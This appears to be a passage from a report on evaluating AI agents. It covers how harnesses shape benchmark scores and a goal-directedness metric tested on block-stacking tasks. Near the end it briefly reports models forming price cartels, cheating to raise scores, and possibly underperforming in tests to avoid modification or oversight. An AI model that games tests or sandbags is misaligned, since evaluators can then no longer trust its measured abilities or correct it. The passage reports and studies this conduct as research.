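Both of GPT-6 Astra's results came from the same model, so the harness accounts for the difference. Two months earlier, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI had described a similar case, in which enabling two settings tripled the company's scores on these games (post cited in *DiG-bench*, 2026). But the model also matters a great deal, since much better software would hardly have helped a model that could not work out the rules.

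Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that the same model can have very different levels of agency depending on its tools and surroundings. A language model that can only chat affects the world through the person who reads its answers. With a browser and a company's credit card, the same model can place orders. Memory also matters, because a model that forgets everything between sessions can hardly pursue a goal for a month.

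It seems best, then, to attribute agency to the model and harness together. We do the same with people to some extent. We credit a shopkeeper with her planning even if she keeps a diary, but if her accountant decided what to order and when, we would credit the accountant. A harness that stores a model's notes is like the diary. In Project Vend, people decided that the model must check prices before quoting them, so some of the shop's improvement reflects their planning and not Claude's.

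The choice of harness depends on what researchers want to know. Using the same harness for every model makes rankings fairer, although it may suit some models better than others. The best available harness is the better choice for finding out what a company could deploy now. Running several models in both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would show how much OpenAI's features help models in general and how much they help only OpenAI's models.

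### Being able to pursue a goal and doing so

People who sit the bar exam have every reason to try hard, so examiners can usually treat a poor mark as a lack of ability. An AI may have an ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

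goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

In one task, the model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a good strategy was to measure every block several times and take the average. The researchers tested how well the model could measure in a separate task, where its only goal was to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that well.

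Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 18 cm if it measured as well as it can. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

Another task was to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which requires thinking through many arrangements. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands.

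Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 were not fully goal-directed. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

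The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly show the difference between goal-directedness and ability. Both were nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models on the larger task. Models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. In a further task, the tower fell down partway through, and most models rebuilt it about as readily as their other scores would suggest.

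The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its results a little but left them well below what it could do. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, so taking only one measurement per block may serve that goal rather than reflect laziness. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility and claim to measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They ruled out the greater length of the combined tasks as the cause, and their logs show that the models nearly always understood how the parts fitted together. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say a robust measure would need hundreds of tasks in many settings. The models are also old now, and newer ones that can work on software for hours may be much more persistent.

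More goal-directedness is not always better. Everitt and colleagues remark that it is good to make money, but not by fraud. The price cartels in Vending-Bench and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating both seem to come from a model pursuing a score too single-mindedly, and a test that scores only the final result will reward this.

Some researchers doubt that behaviour alone can show which goals a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) treats goals as something observers attribute to a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because that is useful to it, and cites evidence that models sometimes underperform during tests, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, such a model would wrongly seem poorly motivated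 if it held back only on the larger tasks, or seem to lack the ability if it held back on the small ones too.
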